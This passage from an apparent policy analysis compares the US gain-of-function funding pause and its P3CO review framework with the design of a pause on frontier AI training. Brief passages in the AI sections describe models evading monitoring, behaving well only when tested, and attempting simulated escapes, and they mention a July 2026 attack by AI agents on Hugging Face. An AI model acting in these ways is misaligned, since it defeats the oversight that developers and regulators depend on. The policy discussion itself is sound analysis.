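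The two sides also estimated different things. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, including careless ones, while Fouchier described a single laboratory working as intended. Officials writing a rule for every federally funded laboratory need an estimate closer to the average, although they could reasonably require the precautions Fouchier took.

Another reason to distrust Fouchier's figure is that when a calculated probability is so small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than the result. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that his assumptions are wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right, that possibility alone adds about three times as much risk as his entire estimate.

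Better data would have narrowed the dispute. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who had helped write the assessment, called for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen. The NSABB had also recommended that the government consider collecting such data, so that later rules could rely less on guesses.

### The same calculation for a training run

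An assessor could try the same multiplication on a frontier training run. The three quantities would be the chance that the run produces a model with a dangerous ability or tendency, the chance that the developer's safeguards fail to contain it, and the harm that would result.

The first quantity is a forecast, and informed people get such forecasts wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% in 2026. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. An assessor can improve on a forecast by testing the model at intervals during training, but by then the company has already begun making the model.

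Past accidents are little help in estimating the second quantity. Lipsitch and Inglesby needed counts of both infections and laboratory-years. For AI, incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, are public, but nobody has a count of comparable work that went safely. Even with that count, past rates might not apply to the next model. Gryphon could assume that workers slip with scissors equally often whichever virus they handle, but a more capable model may be better at getting round its safeguards.

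An AI developer can run a model through thousands of simulated escape attempts and count how often the monitoring misses one, which a virologist could not safely do with a virus. An assessor could put those rates into a fault tree. As with Fouchier's calculation, the danger is that a single cause defeats several safeguards. A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, in which case all the measured rates would be too low.

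The consequences are the hardest part to estimate, because AI has nothing like the epidemic models that virologists have tested against real outbreaks. Without such models, an assessor could follow Gryphon's approach to deliberate releases and calculate how often an event such as the theft of a model's weights would have to lead to a disaster of a given size for the risk to outweigh the benefits. Officials could then judge whether that rate was plausible.

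Comparing a new model with an existing one is much easier. Evaluators can give both models the same tests, or ask people to attempt a task with the new model, the old one, and neither. These comparisons measure what the new model adds and don't require a record of past accidents.

It also brings back the comparator problem in a form that did not arise with viruses, because AI developers replace the comparator every few months. Suppose each new model is one and a half times as dangerous as the last. Each step would be smaller than the twofold difference that the NSABB considered hard to interpret, but after six models the danger would be eleven times greater. Published weights have a similar effect. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, a developer can argue that its own model adds little, just as Gryphon found little remaining information risk in flu research. An assessor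 should therefore compare every new model with both the latest one and a fixed older one, chosen before the pause, to catch a danger that builds up in small steps.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR came closest to such an assessment in November 2026. It examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix a model's faults. METR did not weigh benefits or estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so its study resembles one part of Gryphon's work.

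*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

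Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. After October 2025 it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

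The estimate uses an earlier period at Anthropic as its baseline, which affects the result. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

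Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what METR's headline number implied, as Klotz had done with Gryphon's figures. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Progress comes from more computation and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation has not sped up, effective labour must grow by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate of the growth in labour to about ten times.

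Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement is encouraging but does not confirm her assumptions. It does show why employees can become much faster while the company's progress speeds up much less.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence removed, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, a figure that any scheme to limit research computing would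 need.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. This reason has merit beyond commercial interest, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. The journals faced a similar dilemma over the bird flu papers in 2011. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR has its own weak points. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

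A second document shows what an outside reader with access to private material can catch. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The company's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private data to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

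METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's February report more severely, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In the same week as METR's review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra took METR's findings as a sign that the company had already crossed it.

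The threshold requires a twofold change, but METR's main estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, so evaluators can be fairly sure that progress has sped up without knowing whether the company has met the threshold. The NSABB found the same weakness in Gryphon's smaller ratios. An exit condition for a training pause would need a wider margin, or a rule for which side the uncertainty counts against when the range includes the threshold.

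Publication matters as much as the threshold. Klotz could finish his critique 22 days after the date on Gryphon's draft because the draft was public and contained the figures he needed. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the main evidence in the same way. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of METR's access but thinks Congress should demand the full report. An agency that commissioned an assessment during a training pause could have a second, independent team repeat the analysis on the same secret data. The public version would name the comparators and show the calculation, with ranges in place of secret figures.

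## Writing the rule that ends the pause

After Gryphon finished its assessment, officials still needed a rule for deciding on individual grant applications. The NSABB recommended one in May 2016, the White House reworked it as guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted it that December as the P3CO framework. Officials kept the board's basic scheme but loosened some of its tests and postponed acting on its recommendation to cover privately funded research.

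### What the board recommended

The NSABB wanted extra oversight only for what it called gain-of-function research of concern. It defined this research by the pathogen that scientists could reasonably expect to produce, which had to have both of these traits:

- It is likely highly transmissible and likely capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" in humans.
- It is likely highly virulent and likely to cause significant illness or death in humans.

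Spread counted as uncontrollable if health officials could do little except isolate patients and quarantine their contacts, for instance because people had no immunity. The board adopted its working group's text with a few minor edits. One edit accounted for countries that cannot deploy vaccines and drugs, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

This definition corrected several faults in the 2014 wording. It covered any pathogen instead of three named viruses, and it concerned danger to humans instead of mammals, so an experiment that only made MERS worse for mice no longer counted. A project did not have to add both traits. Work expected to make an already deadly virus spread easily was enough. CIDRAP reported that Lipsitch, who had criticised the 2014 definition, thought officials had now defined the most worrying research appropriately.

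The board considered listing experiments that nobody should do, but decided against it. It accepted that some studies carry risks their benefits cannot justify. But it thought reviewers could rarely identify them from a general description, because the balance of risk and benefit depends on the details of a proposal and changes as new diseases and treatments appear. Instead, it wrote eight principles and advised the government to fund only projects that satisfied all of them.

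The board also recommended an outside advisory body to examine how the policy was working, and a way to collect data on laboratory accidents. At the final meeting one member, Patrick Fitch, proposed also collecting the decisions of universities' own review committees, so that one committee would not approve what another had flagged. The board called for oversight of all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it. It thought that exempting privately funded research would be inconsistent, since the danger was the same.

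### How the wording changed

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned this advice into guidance for government departments. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) replaced the board's term with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Such a pathogen has the same two traits, results from enhancing its transmissibility or virulence, and does not occur in nature. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) repeats that definition and, almost word for word, OSTP's version of the eight principles, which it calls criteria:

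1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a potential future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
5. The scientist and institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
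6. The researchers will communicate their results responsibly.
7. The form of funding lets officials manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

| Provision | NSABB, May 2016 | White House guidance, January 2017 | P3CO framework, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Generating a pathogen of concern | Creating, transferring or using one | Same as guidance |
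| Scientific quality | Meritorious, with high impact on its field | Scientifically sound | Same as guidance |
| Link to natural threats | Pathogen able to "arise by natural processes" | Pathogen a "credible source" of a future pandemic | Same as guidance |
| Results | Broadly shared | Responsibly communicated | Same as guidance |
| Private funding | Oversight whatever the source of funds | Question deferred until after a first evaluation | Covers only HHS funding |
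| Later scrutiny | Outside advisory body | Evaluation led by White House staff within a year of adoption | HHS asks the NSABB to review the process periodically |
| Force | Advice | Not binding on agencies | HHS policy for its own funding |

The first change made the rule stricter, because a laboratory that only wanted to receive or use an enhanced virus now needed review too. Most of the other changes loosened it. As Epstein notes, the NSABB replaced the 2013 rule's requirement that research address an important public health question with a broader requirement of scientific merit and high impact, and by 2017 the research only had to be sound. Reviewers could still consider its importance when they compared risks with benefits, but importance was no longer a separate requirement.

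The requirement linking research to natural threats changed more substantially. The NSABB would have refused funding for a pathogen "highly unlikely to arise in nature", because making one creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Read literally, the 2017 wording lets a project qualify because of the danger it creates. A virus that could never evolve in the wild might still pass, because a laboratory accident with it could also start a pandemic.

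The looser wording can be defended. The board admitted that predicting which pathogens will emerge in nature is difficult, so reviewers would often lack the knowledge its own test required. A government may also want to study a virus that an attacker could build. But neither of the 2017 texts gives these reasons or explains what makes a source credible, so reviewers had to decide for themselves which sources were credible.

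### Guidance without an order

OSTP's guidance was not binding on agencies and came with no extra money, but the funding pause gave agencies a reason to follow it. An agency that adopted a review process consistent with the guidance satisfied the requirements for lifting its own pause and could fund this kind of research again (Congressional Research Service, 2022). An agency that did not want to fund the research had no reason to write a rule.

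HHS lifted the pause on its own research by adopting the P3CO framework, and it appears to have been the only department to do so. Any department that did not would have remained under the 2014 pause, at least on paper. This made little difference to the research, since HHS had funded most of it through NIH. The guidance was written for the whole government, but its review process operated in only one department.

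The White House also lost its leverage once HHS resumed funding. OSTP had promised to consider privately funded research, but only after the first evaluation of its guidance. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) still described that evaluation as yet to come, more than two years after HHS adopted its framework. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2017 guidance, acknowledges that stopping dangerous work by all American organisations would need further legislation. Officials drafting a training pause should therefore settle the hardest question of scope before the pause ends, while companies still want something from them.

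### One proposal under the P3CO framework

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of whether a bird flu strain could begin to spread through the air among mammals. The strain has killed a third of the few people known to have caught it, but it does not pass between people.

A panel of scientists first scores the application on its merit. If panel members notice that the project might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, an official records this in a note, and NIH instructs the panel not to let it affect the score. NIH staff then look for projects that meet the definition among the applications that scored well enough for funding. This strain is already highly virulent and the team may make it transmissible, so staff should refer the project to HHS. If staff decide that nobody could reasonably expect a transmissible virus, the application proceeds as usual, without HHS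 review.

HHS convenes a group with expertise ranging from laboratory safety to law, ethics and public health. The group studies the project's risk-benefit analysis and its plan for reducing the risks. It takes extra care because the project is expected to increase transmissibility, one of seven effects that call for such care under the framework. Suppose the group accepts the public health case but finds that a weakened strain could answer part of the question and that the university has not planned with local health officials for an accident.

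The group can recommend funding the project, refusing it, or funding it on condition that the team modifies certain experiments or adds safety measures. Here it recommends funding if the team uses the weakened strain where it can and completes the accident plan. If the project had still failed any one of the eight criteria, the group would have had to recommend refusal.

NIH then makes the decision. This is formally weaker than the 2013 rule for H5N1, which let department-level reviewers issue a final refusal. However, OSTP's guidance told agencies to consider only projects that met the principles. NIH writes the conditions into the grant and reports its decision to HHS and OSTP. The conditions might include evidence that existing drugs work against the new virus, or a plan for publishing the results. The NSABB had suggested naming in advance the results that would make a team stop and reassess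 the risks, much as NIH had required of EcoHealth.

### Weak points and their defence

HHS put its review group at department level, but the group could review only the projects referred by staff at NIH, the funding agency. Kenneth Berns had already pointed out NIH's vested interest in the research, and OSTP encouraged departments to put oversight in offices that did not report to the head of the agency proposing to fund the work.

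This arrangement made some sense, because NIH staff know the science and read the applications anyway, and sending every virus study to a department-level group would have made the few dangerous ones harder to spot. But the group could have checked a sample of the projects that NIH did not refer. The 2026 policy provides for such checks. Scientists must attest in writing whether their work meets the definition, and a new independent review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If it audits that many at random, a project wrongly declared harmless has a one-in-four chance of being picked. That chance is modest, but it gives scientists and institutions a reason to answer carefully, especially as a false answer can cost them federal funding for up to five years.

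Inglesby objected to the P3CO framework's exemption for surveillance. He told CIDRAP that a new strain is just as dangerous if it was made to help monitor wild viruses. He also noted that experts seriously disputed whether such strains help surveillance at all. Under the framework, a pathogen modified during surveillance or vaccine production did not count as enhanced, even if it had become more transmissible. This exemption was wider than the one in the funding pause, which had not covered tests expected to make a natural strain more dangerous.

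When the NSABB later proposed removing these exemptions, Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023), in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, replied that surveillance and vaccines are society's main defences against pandemics. They doubted that scientists could have tracked the COVID-19 virus and developed vaccines as quickly in its first year if each step had needed extra review. They argued that even expedited review would cause delay, and that surveillance is of little use after the event. This is a strong argument for letting laboratories collect samples, sequence them and grow vaccine strains without asking permission. It is a weaker argument for exempting a planned experiment that takes months to prepare. An exemption for listed routine activities, rather than for anything done for a worthy purpose, would largely meet both objections.

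Lipsitch criticised the requirement that no safer method could answer the same question. If the question is whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty, so the project always passes this test. He also thought such answers were not very useful, because every strain in nature is different. The test is reasonable in principle, since reviewers should not reject an experiment in favour of a safer one that would teach them nothing relevant. The NSABB also expected reviewers to look critically for alternatives giving "the same or very similar information", and they could in theory reject a pointless question when they weighed risks against benefits. Still, *Research Reviews*, a record kept by ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, shows that the reviewers found no adequate safer method for either project they approved.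 That is consistent with Lipsitch's prediction, though it doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. The surest remedy is for reviewers to write the question themselves, in terms of what health officials need to know.

Inglesby would also have liked to see the framework working before the government ended the pause. HHS published it on the day NIH resumed funding, so nobody outside the government had seen it applied to a real proposal. By then some laboratories had waited three years, and Paul Duprex, a Boston University microbiologist, was pleased that they had some clarity. HHS could have served both interests by reviewing one or two of the blocked projects before lifting the pause and publishing what it learned.

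In 2020, after the reviews had begun, Inglesby and Lipsitch complained that HHS had not disclosed who took part, how they had weighed the risks and benefits, or at what level of government someone had given final approval. They wanted HHS to publish each analysis, with any dissent, before releasing money, and the NIH director or the health secretary to sign every approval. The NIH director already had to sign off on some experiments that create drug-resistant microbes. Inglesby and Lipsitch would have let officials leave out competitive details where this did not obscure the decision. Researchers have a legitimate interest in keeping unpublished ideas from competitors, and some details could help an attacker, but secrecy about the reviewers' reasons is much harder to defend.

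### What could end a training pause

A training pause could end on a fixed date, when officials publish a rule, when someone shows that training has become safe enough, or one run at a time as an agency approves each. This choice determines who benefits from delay and what a company must do to resume training.

The simplest rule ends the pause on a set date. The 2023 open letter and Amodei's proposed waiting period both specify a length of time. Companies can plan around a date, and an agency cannot prolong the pause by working slowly. But training resumes even if nobody has made it safer, and a company can spend the pause preparing a larger run to start as soon as it ends. A date suits a short pause for a specific task, such as repairing a security flaw.

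The funding pause ended with a published rule. This exit condition guarantees some oversight when the work restarts, but it lets the pause end even if the rule is poor or its reviewers aren't ready. The U.S. Government set a slightly stricter condition in its 2026 policy, which keeps the current suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in place until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review mechanisms. The guidance is due within 180 days, by 16 January 2027. A training pause should copy the second requirement, because a rule is of little use without people to apply it.

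Ending a pause when training is found to be safe best fits the reason for pausing. Most of the thresholds that AI companies already publish mark the point where a danger begins, so they are less suitable for this than they look. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, whether the company has observed the doubling or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

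A threshold based on expectations is sensible for a warning, since waiting for proof could mean reacting too late, but it would work badly for deciding when to end a pause. A pause does not remove the abilities of existing models, and Anthropic's expectations about its next models would be much the same after six weeks without training. If the company had stopped until it no longer met the threshold, it might never have resumed. The delay it announced 20 days later instead depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety.

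OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closer to an exit condition. One of its "Critical" thresholds is a model that can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. This gives the company something to work towards, but OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. The two companies would also stop at different points, the other at a doubling and OpenAI at a fivefold speed-up from a different baseline. A pause covering both would need one figure and one baseline.

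A finding about safeguards has to be specific enough to test. An agency might require that outside specialists fail to steal a model's weights in an agreed number of weeks, or that monitoring software catch a model's attempts to evade it. The number of attempts matters as much as the score. If the software catches all of 300 independent attempts, the agency can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1% of such attempts (three divided by 300). After 3,000 attempts without a miss, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Even then, the result holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

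This exit condition is risky because there may be no known way to meet it. Some supporters of a pause would accept that because they believe nobody should train a model without knowing how to control it. But legislators who vote for a temporary halt should know whether they are voting for a ban that lasts until a scientific breakthrough.

Approving each training run separately would follow the P3CO model. That model suits AI better than it suited virology in one respect. Only a few companies can pay for frontier training runs, and each starts few of them, so reviewers would not have to search thousands of applications for the dangerous ones, though repeated rounds of reinforcement learning would add to the number. Reviewing runs quickly enough would be harder. The 2026 policy gives the new biological review body a target of 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. A 90-day wait would be a serious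 delay for a company that releases a model every three months, unless the review overlapped with its preparations.

These conditions work better together. An exit clause for a pause that an agency had ordered might provide that:

1. No company may resume frontier training until the agency has published its rule and appointed its reviewers. If the agency misses its deadline, the provisional rule takes effect and the reviewers apply that.
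2. Before the first approval, the agency tries the rule on at least one real application and publishes what it learned.
3. The agency approves a run only if outside evaluators find that the company's security and monitoring meet a published standard for the abilities the run may produce.
4. The agency decides within 90 days of a complete application. A named official signs the decision and publishes the reasons, with only sensitive details removed.
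5. Evaluators test the model during training, and a result specified in advance stops the run until the agency has reviewed it again.

Under this draft, each company would resume when it qualified, as each department could in 2017. The first to meet the standard would gain a lead, which would give companies a strong reason to invest in safety but also to press the agency for quick approval. Their rivals would have a reason to object to that approval. Making everyone wait for the slowest company would end this contest over approvals, but it would also let a company with weak safeguards hold back its competitors without falling behind them.

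### Which criteria fit a training run

Of the eight P3CO criteria, the requirement that a scientist and institution show they can work safely applies best to AI training. A company would have to show that it can protect the model's weights, monitor the model and shut it down. The criterion requires "demonstrated" capacity, which should mean a track record as well as a plan, so reviewers would look at past incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

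The comparison of risks and benefits also carries over to AI, as do the measurement problems that Gryphon had. Reviewers would have to separate benefits to society from the company's revenue. This mattered less in 2017 because a university virologist could not expect to make billions of dollars from an experiment.

The search for a safer alternative is useful only if the company does not choose the question the training run is meant to answer. If the question is how to build the most capable model in the world, no smaller run can answer it and every application passes. Lipsitch feared the same outcome for ferret experiments. Reviewers could instead ask which medical, scientific or commercial uses the company has in mind, and whether an existing model with better tools could serve them.

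Some criteria need a different mechanism for AI. Where there is no grant agreement, a licence or statute would have to create the duty to accept oversight throughout a training run. The criterion that results be communicated responsibly would cover the release of the model as well as papers about it. Reviewers should be especially careful about plans to publish the weights, because nobody can undo publication.

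The test of scientific soundness would do little to reduce risk, because a well-engineered training run can still be dangerous and companies already have every reason not to waste money on a badly designed one. Ethical justification applies in principle, since people who never agreed to the risk would share it. But the P3CO framework lists values to consider, among them justice and scientific freedom, without ranking them. For AI, the agency would need to say more about how reviewers should choose when those values conflict, or reviewers could use the criterion to justify any decision.

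The "credible source" criterion should not carry over to AI at all. It rests on the idea that nature may produce the virus anyway, so studying it first could help people prepare. The closest equivalent for AI is a company's claim that rivals will build the model if it does not. But rivals, unlike nature, speed up or slow down in response to one another. If companies could meet the criterion by pointing to their rivals, all of them would pass, and their approvals would help make the claim true. If a developer outside the pause is close to building such a model, reviewers can consider that when they weigh risks against benefits, and the company would have to support the claim with evidence.

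## Judging what the pause achieved and what it cost

The funding pause produced a narrower definition of dangerous research, a standing review process and a large body of analysis. It also halted eleven projects for three years. The rule that ended the pause governed this research for a little over seven years, until another president suspended the work again in May 2025.

### What would count as success

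Officials paused the research in 2014 because laboratory accidents had made them question whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and they promised a policy for deciding future cases. By those aims, a successful pause would have led to fewer experiments likely to produce a dangerous virus, better decisions about the ones that went ahead, more reason for the public to trust those decisions, and a policy that outlasted the administration that wrote it.

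The pause deserves credit only for results that officials could not have achieved without it. HHS was already reviewing some bird flu projects under its 2013 rule. It had extended that rule to a second virus within six months without stopping any research, and could perhaps have done so again. But nobody had written a general policy in the years after the bird flu controversy began, and the pause gave any agency that wanted to fund this work a reason to adopt one.

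### Fewer dangerous experiments

Ten of the 21 stopped projects received exceptions, and the other eleven stayed blocked until December 2017. At least two of the stopped projects later went ahead. According to ASPR, both concerned how bird flu viruses might spread through the air or between mammals. Scientific reviewers had approved them in 2013. HHS reviewed them again in 2018 and asked for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, released the money in 2019. The pause delayed the dangerous experiments in these two projects by more than four years and made them somewhat safer, but did not prevent them.

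HHS reviewed only two more projects under the P3CO framework, one referred in 2019 and one in 2024, and NIH did not fund the work with enhanced pathogens in either. That brought the total to four reviews in seven years.

The number might be this low because the framework led scientists to drop some dangerous experiments before HHS saw them. When NIAID's committee thinks a project needs department-level review, the scientists can go through the review, remove the work that triggers it, or submit a new proposal. But NIAID might also have referred too few projects. HHS has not published how many proposals scientists rewrote or NIAID decided not to refer, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

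### Better decisions

In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed the framework against five standards it had earlier applied to nuclear safety: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. The framework fell short on the first two, and HHS disclosed too little for GAO to judge the third.

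The main problem with the reviews was that HHS could examine only the projects a funding agency referred, and the test for referral was still whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen. One expert told GAO that some people might read this as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials called it well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance on applying it, which told staff to refer doubtful cases. The same phrase had caused the dispute over the bat coronavirus grant in 2016, and its meaning was still unsettled after three years of review.

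HHS kept the reviewers' names secret because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but it does not explain why HHS also withheld how the reviewers applied the criteria and what their qualifications were, which GAO thought HHS could safely publish.

Part of the system worked. GAO checked the two approved projects and found that NIAID's grant conditions, including extra reporting, matched the reviewers' recommendations.

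The 2019 project is harder to assess because the official accounts differ. GAO says the reviewers found it acceptable with additional safety measures, and that NIH then funded a revised version that used other methods. ASPR says the reviewers found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. Both may be true, if the reviewers rejected the original plan but would have accepted a safer one. In that case NIH, which critics expected to be too lenient with its own projects, was more cautious than the department reviewing them. This explanation is a guess, because HHS has not published the proposal or the reviewers' reasons.

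An anonymous scientist told Undark about what is probably the 2024 case. In February 2022, the scientist's team asked NIH to fund a study of why certain mutations helped the COVID-19 virus spread. The mutations already existed in nature, and the team planned to use a weakened virus. The team argued that the project did not need special review, but NIH disagreed. The reviewers asked for many safety documents but provided no template, and the team did not submit its complete materials until January 2024. The rejection came that July, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

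This is the scientist's account, and HHS did not answer the specific complaints in it. Imperiale, who had advised on the 2011 bird flu papers, said he would need more information to judge whether the work was dangerous, but he was sure that the review had taken too long. A reviewer can properly refuse an experiment that has lost its value, but here the review process seems to have caused some of that loss.

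### The evaluation that did not happen on time

Under its 2017 guidance, the White House was supposed to lead an evaluation within a year of an agency adopting a review process, which for HHS meant by December 2018. That evaluation does not seem to have happened. GAO's history of the framework mentions none, and Inglesby and Lipsitch were still waiting for it in 2020.

The first review GAO mentions began in January 2020, when HHS asked the NSABB for advice on how much to disclose about this research and how well the policies were working. In February 2022, the government revised the request and asked the board to evaluate both the White House guidance and the HHS framework (NSABB 2023). The board reported its findings more than five years after HHS adopted the framework.

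The board concluded that the definition was too narrow and wanted to include some pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent. It had recommended the narrower wording itself in 2016, which is usually counted among the main achievements of the pause, but reconsidered after COVID-19. The virus killed a far smaller percentage of the people it infected than SARS or MERS did, but it infected so many that millions died. The 2016 definition was still an improvement on the 2014 one, but its virulence threshold was high enough that reviewers could disagree about whether a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 qualified.

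In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS had done neither by December 2025. Federal departments usually followed such advice, implementing 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety of pathogen research over the previous decade.

The risk-benefit study that NIH commissioned during the pause has lasted better than the rule, and was still a standard reference a decade later. GAO reviewed literature from 2019 to 2024 for its 2026 report, but made an exception for a 2016 report because it summarised that study.

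### Public trust

The evidence on trust is indirect. By September 2024, 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee supported a bill that would move the power to approve gain-of-function research from NIH to a board appointed by the president. Florida had restricted such research by law the year before. Legislators evidently did not think the existing reviews were enough. But most of this distrust arose after the pandemic began, and had as much to do with the Wuhan laboratory as with anything decided in 2017.

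HHS could have done more to earn trust. GAO found that HHS agencies give the White House information about research risks and safety measures that they do not give the public. CDC and ASPR officials favoured publishing more, such as the number of projects refused because of their risks. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

Many virologists came to distrust the system as well. An anonymous scientist quoted in Undark said people in the field "have no idea what's allowed and what's not". Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, said colleagues had become reluctant to speak publicly because they feared harassment. Clearer rules might have reduced the confusion, but they would have done little about the fear of harassment.

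### What the pause cost

At least two of the stopped projects later resumed, so Francis Collins was not right about all of them when he said, as the pause ended, that the projects still stalled were probably obsolete. If those two were among the eleven that never received exceptions, at most nine projects were lost. The two teams lost particular experiments and several years, but they kept their grants, which NIH let them spend on other research during the pause.

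How much that mattered depends on how valuable the experiments were, which experts still dispute. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one considered the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had let scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus to test a vaccine. One opponent said that companies develop vaccines against natural diseases, and that nobody knows whether a mutation found in a laboratory will ever appear in nature.

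For the effect on researchers there is only testimony, most of it collected by Undark about ten years after the pause began:

- Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois said that NIH held up one of his grants for a few months, although he considered the flu strain low-risk.
- Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins said that all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu stopped. He suspected that grant reviewers had wrongly thought it was dangerous.
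- Anice Lowen of Emory University said that shifting expectations are hardest on trainees, who may spend two or three years on a project before discovering that they cannot continue or publish it.
- Seema Lakdawala, also now at Emory, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. In 2017 her university called the police to confiscate weakened flu viruses that it believed were subject to special security rules. She hired a lawyer, and said that the university later admitted the viruses were not dangerous. The university said it had followed the proper procedures.

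These accounts are credible, but not all of them describe harm caused by the funding pause. The confiscation in Lakdawala's laboratory concerned separate security rules, and she associated it with the suspicion that followed the 2014 accidents. That suspicion might have developed without a pause. The accounts also come from people who stayed in virology. Nobody seems to have counted the students who chose another field, and losing them might have been the greatest harm.

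In 2014 Shea warned that research might move to countries with fewer restrictions. The only later evidence is from Undark's anonymous scientist, who worried that "these rules aren't everywhere" and wondered who would do the work instead. Work could move only if someone abroad was willing to pay for it, because the pause also stopped American funding for research in other countries. Comparing each country's grants and papers before and after 2014 would show whether research moved.

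The direct effect was small relative to NIH's work as a whole. The 18 grants and contracts that officials first identified equal 1.8% of the 1,008 grants that NIAID issued in the 2013 fiscal year. This overstates the share, because the 18 included awards from earlier years while the 1,008 covers only one year. The effect within the specialty was much larger. Imperiale estimated that only about a dozen laboratories in the world, and a handful in the United States, do the most dangerous kind of gain-of-function research. Eleven blocked projects could have been most of the work those few American laboratories wanted to do.

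### Why nobody can say whether it prevented an accident

No known accident came from the stopped projects, but this would probably have been true without the pause. Eleven projects stopped for 1,159 days add up to about 35 years of work. If each project carried the same risk as a laboratory working full time with a transmissible flu virus, the estimates that critics and supporters made at the time give these results:

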